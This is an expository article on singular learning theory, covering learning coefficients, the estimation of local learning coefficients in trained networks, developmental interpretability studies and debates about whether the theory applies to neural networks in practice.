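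Aoyagi extended the calculation to linear networks of any depth in 2024, and researchers now use these networks to test estimators of λ. When the true function is zero and every layer has width four, λ is 8 with one weight matrix, 6 with two, 5.5 with three and 5 with four. It stays at 5 for deeper networks, even though each further matrix adds 16 parameters. With four matrices, the product becomes zero with the fewest conditions when each matrix lowers the rank by one, which takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 conditions. Extra matrices can keep full rank and add no conditions.

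The two-layer formula can also apply to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method. LoRA freezes a large weight matrix and adds to it a product BA of two thin matrices, which are the only parts trained. Ferry and colleagues assume that the network has a single output, which changes linearly with the update. Under this assumption, λ follows the formula above if the data can distinguish all the relevant low-rank updates. Adapting a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16 takes 131,072 parameters, so d/2 is 65,536. The formula gives λ = 65,408 if the ideal update has rank 16, and λ = 32,736 if no update is needed.

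The surrounding network can make some updates undetectable from the data, which lowers λ further. Ferry and colleagues calculate λ for a 2 × 2 matrix adapted at rank one, with four parameters and a true update that changes only the top-left entry. Near the true parameter, λ is 3/2 when the data determine every entry of the update. It falls to 1 when the data carry no information about one off-diagonal entry. If they carry no information about the other off-diagonal entry either, λ stays at 1 but m rises to 2. The size and rank of the adapted layer are therefore not enough to calculate λ.

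### Mixtures

The simplest singular mixture has a fixed standard Gaussian and one movable component:

p(x) = (1−a) N(0,1) + a N(b,1).

If the truth is N(0,1), the ratio of model to truth is 1 + a(exp(bx − b²/2) − 1). For small deviations, K is about half the mean squared difference between this ratio and 1, which is ½a²(exp(b²) − 1), or roughly ½a²b². This has the same form as the crossing in the table of simple losses, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, while d/2 = 1. At n = 1,000, the penalty ½ log n − log log n is about 1.5, compared with 6.9 for BIC.

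Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, analyzes a two-component binomial mixture in which both success probabilities and the mixing weight are unknown. Each observation is the number of successes in two trials, and the true distribution has a single success probability of 1/2. Where both components match the true distribution and have equal weights, the leading part of K is θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴ in suitable coordinates. The mixing weight does not appear in this expression, and λ there is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, half the regular value of 3/2.

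Yamazaki and Watanabe published upper bounds for larger mixtures in 2003. Simple bounds follow because a mixture can still match the true distribution if a spare component is empty or coincides with a needed one. For Gaussian components with known variance in N dimensions, emptying a component requires one weight to be zero, which adds 1/2 to the bound. Merging it with a needed component requires N coordinates to match, but small mismatches enter K only to the fourth power, so this adds N/4. With five components in ten dimensions and a true distribution that needs two, the needed components contribute 10.5. Emptying the other three gives λ ≤ 12 and merging them gives λ ≤ 18, both below the regular value of 27.

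These figures hold for a prior density that is positive and finite at zero weight. Statisticians often use a Dirichlet prior, whose density at a small weight a is proportional to a^(φ−1). Emptying a component then adds φ/2 to the bound instead of 1/2. In the ten-dimensional example, φ = 0.1 lowers the bound from 12 to 10.65, and when φ is above 5, merging a component adds less to the bound than emptying it.

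In the two-parameter mixture, λ is min(φ/2, 1/2). The posterior concentrates where the extra component has zero weight if φ is below 1, and where it has positive weight but coincides with the fixed component if φ is above 1. Watanabe's 2024 review describes this switch as a phase transition, with posteriors that may lie far apart in parameter space. A researcher who interprets the fitted components could therefore reach different conclusions depending on φ, even though the predictive distributions are nearly the same.

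### Choosing a model when λ depends on the truth

Exact values of λ could replace d/2 in BIC, but looking them up requires knowing the true distribution. In a linear network with four inputs, two hidden units and four outputs, λ is 3.5, 5 or 6 depending on whether the true rank is 0, 1 or 2. A statistician trying to find the rank would therefore need to know it already to calculate the penalty.

Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, avoid this circularity with the singular BIC (sBIC). For each candidate model and each possible true rank it covers, sBIC multiplies the maximized likelihood by n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). The model's score is the logarithm of a weighted average of these products. Each rank's weight is proportional to the evidence for the model of that rank, which comes from the same procedure. One can solve the resulting equations in order,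 starting with the smallest model. The method needs a maximum-likelihood fit and a table of learning coefficients but no posterior sampling. According to Watanabe, its error relative to the true free energy grows more slowly than log n, unlike BIC's.

### Small λ and simple functions

In the tanh and linear examples, λ is smallest when the truth is simplest. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory does not show that Bayesian learning favours simple functions in general, or that such a preference explains why neural networks generalize. λ depends on how a model encodes its functions, and a model can encode a complicated function in a very degenerate way.

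Skalse's example is a 15-parameter model of fourth-degree polynomials in which the coefficient of x^k is a product of k + 1 parameters. Skalse fits it to a single data point and argues that it favours a complicated solution, because more directions in parameter space leave that solution unchanged. But the constant term is a single parameter that enters the prediction linearly, so λ is 1/2 at every solution and does not favour the complicated one. With enough different inputs to determine all five coefficients, λ is 5/2 for every polynomial. Only the multiplicity then differs (10 for x and 7 for x⁴), which slightly favours the simpler function.

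The general point is still correct, as a model with two parameters shows:

f(x) = u⁴x + (1 − (1−v)⁴)x⁴.

Suppose every observation is at x = 1 and the true value there is 1. The loss is then proportional to (u⁴ − (1−v)⁴)². At u = 1, v = 0, the function is x. The loss there rises quadratically in one direction and is flat in the other, so λ = 1/2. At u = 0, v = 1, the function is x⁴. Two lines of zero-loss parameters cross there and the loss is of eighth order, so λ = 2/8 = 1/4. The posterior weight near x⁴ therefore grows relative to the weight near x by a factor of n^(1/4), which is 10 at n = 10,000. At x = 2, the function x gives 2 and x⁴ gives 16.

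This does not contradict Watanabe's theorem, which concerns new data from the same source. Here, new data also have x = 1, where both functions give the correct output. Data with varied inputs would rule out the wrong function, but the model would still learn x⁴ more efficiently than x, with λ = 1/4 if the truth is x⁴ and λ = 1 if it is x.

Daniel Murfet replied to Skalse that λ measures how hard it is to represent a distribution with a particular model, not the complexity of the distribution itself. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to explaining how an overparameterized model can generalize at all when BIC would penalize it so heavily, subject to doubts about the large-n limit and the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. But he said the theory does not explain why neural networks, out of all overparameterized models, generalize on real data, and that an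 explanation would have to use facts specific to neural networks. Skalse agreed that this was the criticism, and added that small λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks.

Murfet and Skalse still disagree about where to look for an answer. Murfet thinks it is progress to have reduced the second question to why the lowest reachable loss, the singular fluctuation ν and λ are all small on natural data. Skalse would study the map from parameters to functions directly, and argues that in neural networks far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones.

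Skalse also wrote that the theory abstracts away from this map and from the prior. Patrick Foré, of the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ depends on both. The theorem holds for any map that meets its conditions, but calculating λ requires the particular map.

Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, shows in another way that the functions alone do not determine λ. Graziani proves that λ keeps its usual value even where the set of functions that a polynomial network can compute crosses itself, if at each parameter that gives the function, small parameter changes still move the function in as many directions as they usually do. In the smallest such network, with output b(ax)^r, the functions form a straight line whose shape is the same at zero as elsewhere, but λ is 1/(2r) for the zero function and 1/2 for every other function the network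 can compute.

The exact values therefore give a partial answer to Murfet's second question. In the tanh and linear networks above, λ is lower when a smaller network of the same kind could compute the truth. This would help explain good generalization if small networks describe real data well. Skalse objected to a similar argument because it assumes that the biases of neural networks match the world, which is what needs explaining.

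## Estimates from trained networks

Nobody has calculated an exact λ for a transformer or any other network in practical use. Researchers instead estimate it by sampling parameters and measuring how far the loss rises above its minimum.

### Sampling at a raised temperature

Let Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(Xᵢ|w) be the average log-loss on the data. The *tempered posterior* at inverse temperature β has density proportional to φ(w) exp(−nβLₙ(w)). It is the ordinary posterior when β = 1 and gives more weight to parameters with higher loss as β falls.

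The volume law predicts the average excess loss under the posterior at inverse temperature β. If m = 1, the prior density of an excess loss t is proportional to t^(λ−1) near zero, and the data contribute a factor of about exp(−nβt). The product is proportional to a gamma density with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying this mean by n gives λ/β, which at β = 1/log n equals λ log n, the complexity term in the free energy.

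Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, defines the WBIC as the average of nLₙ(w) over the tempered posterior at inverse temperature 1/log n, and proves that it matches the free energy up to terms smaller than log n. The proof needs the finite-variance condition, but the model does not have to contain the true distribution. WBIC needs samples at only one temperature, while computing the free energy directly needs samples at a series of temperatures. WBIC also does not require a table of known learning coefficients.

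Averages at two temperatures give λ itself, because the unknown minimum loss cancels:

λ̂ = (E_β₁[nLₙ] − E_β₂[nLₙ]) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂).

Watanabe tested this on two-layer linear networks with six inputs and six outputs. The true matrix had rank three, and each of 100 data sets had 500 observations.

| Hidden units | d/2 | Exact λ | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.50 | 0.19 |
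| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.93 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.44 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 24 | 15 | 14.69 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 15.74 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 36 | 17 | 16.53 | 0.88 |

Every mean is within 3% of the exact value. Watanabe attributes the shortfall to terms smaller than log n, including the log log n term when m = 2. WBIC also picked the correct rank in all 100 data sets. The largest of these networks had 72 parameters.

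### Sampling around one trained parameter

A large network raises two further problems. Watanabe's sampler uses the whole data set at every step, which is too slow, and a chain that starts at a trained network may wander off to unrelated solutions. Lau and colleagues therefore add a pull towards the trained parameter w*. They sample from a density proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

and estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) as

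λ̂ = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

With 50,000 training examples, nβ is about 4,620, so an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives an estimate of 46.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) generates the samples. Each step follows the gradient of the tempered loss on a small batch, moves slightly back towards w*, and adds Gaussian noise. A step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

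The pull affects the answer. If the loss near w* is quadratic, a direction with curvature μ adds

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate. The contribution is close to ½ when nβμ is much larger than γ, and close to zero when it is much smaller. The estimate is then a soft count of the directions that the data constrain more tightly than the pull does, and changing γ or β changes which directions count.

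Lau and colleagues compared their estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) with Aoyagi's exact values for deep linear networks and found good agreement up to 100 million parameters. However, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the LLC differs between the optimal parameters of one network. Lau and colleagues generated parameters at random but compared the estimates at all of them with the network's lowest LLC, which is only a lower bound for most of them.

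Hitchcock and Hoogland instead construct optimal parameters whose LLC they know exactly. They tested five samplers at the most degenerate parameters of networks with up to about 100 million weights, and at more typical parameters of networks with up to about 10,000. Every sampler reached an average error near zero at some step size, but a large share of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step size to each weight, based on the optimizers RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks by LLC more reliably. They prefer the RMSProp version because its failures are obvious when the step size is too large. Plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate parameters, and the adaptive samplers overestimated it at typical ones.

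No theorem explains why SGLD estimates work as well as they do. The standard convergence proofs for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, usually a linear one. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than linearly.

For nonlinear networks the exact LLC is usually unknown, so researchers check whether the estimate behaves as a complexity measure should. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss of zero.

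The estimator also assumes that w* is a local minimum, which a network in the middle of training usually has not reached. If the loss slopes at w*, the samples drift toward lower loss and the estimate can be negative. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, builds on a proposal by Imai that needs no baseline loss. The gamma distribution above has variance λ/(nβ)², so (nβ)² times the variance of the loss also estimates λ. A slope inflates this variance, and so does the noise from evaluating the loss on small batches. In five networks that Cai trained on handwritten digits, batch noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40. In all five, the measure with the noise subtracted fell and then rose again, whereas the raw variance fell from epoch 40 to epoch 100.

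### Developmental interpretability

Timaeus, a research organization founded in 2023, made LLC curves a main tool of *developmental interpretability*, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland presents the theory as a starting point for understanding generalization and for building interpretability and alignment tools. Murfet justifies the work by arguing that developers cannot be sure that training data fully encode what they want, so how a model generalizes from the data is arguably central to alignment. By November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had listed the approach among six orientations in interpretability research.

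The best-known study, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland et al., 2025), estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with two attention layers, and the other learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. The study divided each model's training into five stages, with a boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off.

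Hoogland and colleagues matched the first four stages in the language model to changes in behaviour or internal structure. The model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then longer common phrases. Next it formed attention heads that look at the previous token, and finally *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The LLC estimate fell slightly in the third stage while the loss continued to improve, so the LLC does not always rise as the loss falls. They studied two small models and found that the changes coincide, which they treat as suggestive evidence of a link.

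Some networks trained on modular addition memorize the answers long before they suddenly generalize, a phenomenon called grokking. Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob later found that the LLC estimate tracks the description length of the algorithm such a network has learned. In *Structural Inference*, Baker and colleagues (2026) extend the method by measuring *susceptibilities*, the responses of a network's components, averaged over the local posterior, to small changes in the data distribution. Wang and Murfet (2026) address the inverse problem, which they call *patterning*, by calculating which change in the training data should produce a desired internal structure. They used patterning to speed up or delay the formation of induction heads in a small language model.

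### Compression in the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues looked for a way to check LLC estimates in larger models, where no exact values exist. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They rounded each model's weights to coarser and coarser grids and recorded the grid at which the loss had risen by 0.5.

The theory predicts that a larger λ requires a finer rounding grid. Rounding moves the parameter within a small cell. If the cell has to fit into the region where the excess loss is below ε, its volume can be at most that region's volume, V(ε), which requires about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight.

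In models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the required precision rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC over selected ranges of checkpoints, with R² of at least 0.98. Part of this agreement comes from training time, since both rose during training and plotting precision against the training step gives similar curves. The test also concerns only the trend, not the absolute precision. Since λ is at most d/2, the formula gives at most half a bit per weight at a tolerance of 0.5, less than any real grid needs.

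Urdshals and colleagues got weaker results with other kinds of compression. When they replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, the relation mostly held but flattened out late in training for the largest model. When they removed attention heads at random, the loss curves were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30 because estimates were unstable at the only temperature the theory justifies. They acknowledge that λ̂ depends on the temperature in practice, although in principle it should not.

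### A test against a known circuit

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) asked in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* whether the components that carry out a computation are also the ones whose parameters the data constrain most. They used Pythia-1B, whose 16 layers each have eight attention heads and one feedforward block, for a total of 144 components. The model's task was to predict the next closing bracket in a nested sequence such as ( [ ] ).

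Ji and colleagues first identified the circuit without using any geometry. They removed components, restored them and traced their effects to assign roles to 26 components in five steps, from reading the brackets to producing the answer. One set of components tracks which brackets are still open. Deleting the part of their output that carries this information reduced accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting random parts of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

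Then they measured the geometry of all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. Their main measure was the *Fisher trace*, the sum of the loss curvatures over all of a component's parameter directions. They compared it with how much removing the component changed the model's predictions.

Changes in a component's Fisher trace from one checkpoint to the next correlated with changes in its removal effect. After controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step, the median partial rank correlation across components was 0.51, and 97% of components had a positive correlation. But most of this was a trend shared across the model. When Ji and colleagues paired each component's trace with the median removal effect of all components instead of its own, the correlation was still 0.50. The median correlation between the levels of the two quantities, rather than their changes,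 was only 0.15.

The Fisher trace also differs from λ because it adds up curvatures, whereas λ counts constrained directions however steep they are. Ji and colleagues computed such a count too, using the quadratic formula above with a weak pull. Its changes correlated at 0.40 with changes in the component's own removal effect and at 0.13 with the population median, so it was much more specific to the component. For the 26 circuit components, however, the correlation with their own effect was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues suggest that a circuit component gains influence by growing stronger along directions that the data already constrain, which leaves the count unchanged. This makes it hard to follow a known mechanism's growth by tracking its LLC.

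An LLC estimate did better at comparing components within the final checkpoint. Its ranking of all 144 components had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by the effect of removing each one. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, which Ji and colleagues had not used to identify the circuit. They tested one model on one synthetic task.

Their most consequential finding was that SGLD, with standard settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. When they strengthened the pull toward the trained weights enough to preserve the predictions, the samples depended only on that pull and not on the loss. So they drew parameters directly and kept only those that left the predictions almost unchanged. The loss was very nearly quadratic in that region. At one representative setting, including the next term in the expansion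 changed the estimate by 0.032%.

The standard estimates still carry some information. In the same model, the SGLD estimate tracked the formation of a signal for the distance to the last open bracket (0.46), which none of the strictly local quantities did. But the SGLD estimate describes a much wider region than the neighbourhood in which the LLC is defined.

### From the theorem to trained networks

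The estimator measures the region around whatever parameter training has reached, so it does not assume that training works like Bayesian sampling. Anyone who uses λ to explain why training reached that parameter, or left an earlier one, is making that assumption.

Murfet argues that researchers can at least gather evidence that the posterior would make such a move. For large n, the posterior shifts from one region to another with lower loss if the second region has the higher LLC, so researchers can estimate the two LLCs and compare them. In a toy model, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the loss went down in steps during training while the LLC went up in steps, as this would suggest. But Watanabe's theorem describes how the posterior changes as the number of observations grows, and it does not relate this to how gradient descent changes the weights over training steps, often on a fixed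 data set.

*Almost Bayesian* (2026), by Hennick and De Baerdemacker, partly connects the Bayesian theory to stochastic gradient descent. It models gradient descent as diffusion through a fractal landscape, where some low-loss regions are hard to reach. In this model, training resembles a Bayesian sampler corrected for how easily it can reach different regions. Hennick and De Baerdemacker support the model by measuring how weights spread during training, but they do not extend the free-energy theorem to trained networks.

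A different objection would apply even if training were perfectly Bayesian. Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts the theorem but doubts that real networks are ever in the regime it describes. In the worst case, the theorem needs an n that is exponential in some power of the number of parameters. It also needs exact singularities, which a slight change in the loss can destroy.

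For the loss w⁴ + δw² with any positive δ, the model is regular and λ = 1/2. But the quadratic term dominates only where the loss is below about δ². With δ = 0.001, a learner with fewer than about a million observations would behave as if λ were 1/4, the value for the nearby singular loss w⁴. In this example, the exact learning coefficient therefore gives the wrong answer at realistic n.

Vaintrob thinks that large networks often have no such nearby singular loss. Vaintrob's example is a network that approximates a matrix by a product of two others. The theory gives a clear answer if some of the matrix's singular values are zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks, the singular values tend to fall off gradually, roughly as a power law, and Vaintrob reports that treating the small ones as zero gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong. In some networks that learn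 modular addition, the leading term of the free energy comes from the statistics of many neurons, not from any one singularity. Vaintrob still values the experiments with λ̂ as measurements of a thermodynamic quantity that makes sense with or without singularities.

Skalse had raised an earlier version of the finite-data objection, and Murfet replied that whether the asymptotics are valid is an empirical question that theory alone cannot settle. Chen and Murfet (2025) also proved that the temperature sets the resolution at which the loss landscape is probed. A finite-temperature estimate could therefore be informative about structure at one scale even if it differs from the exact λ, as in the example of w⁴ + δw².

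The evidence so far is mixed. In the linear networks, the asymptotic values can be accurate at practical sample sizes. In Pythia-1B, however, the count of constrained directions did not stabilize. Ji and colleagues found no gap between large and small curvatures, and the count rose about sixteenfold when they raised the ratio of nβ to γ from 10⁴ to 10⁶. This supports Vaintrob's claim that λ̂ does not level off, although the theory predicts it should, at least for the quadratic part of the loss that Ji and colleagues could measure.

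Predicting a transition before it happens would be a stronger test than finding a correlation afterward. The free-energy formula can be used to calculate the number of observations at which the posterior should move from one region to another, given their losses and learning coefficients. The transformer and Pythia studies all analyzed checkpoints from completed training runs, and none of them forecast a transition. To forecast one, a researcher would need to know the loss and LLC of a region that training has not yet reached, and how training steps correspond to observations. The patterning experiments come closest. Wang and Murfet calculated in advance which data would speed up or delay the formation of induction heads, but they already knew that the heads would form.
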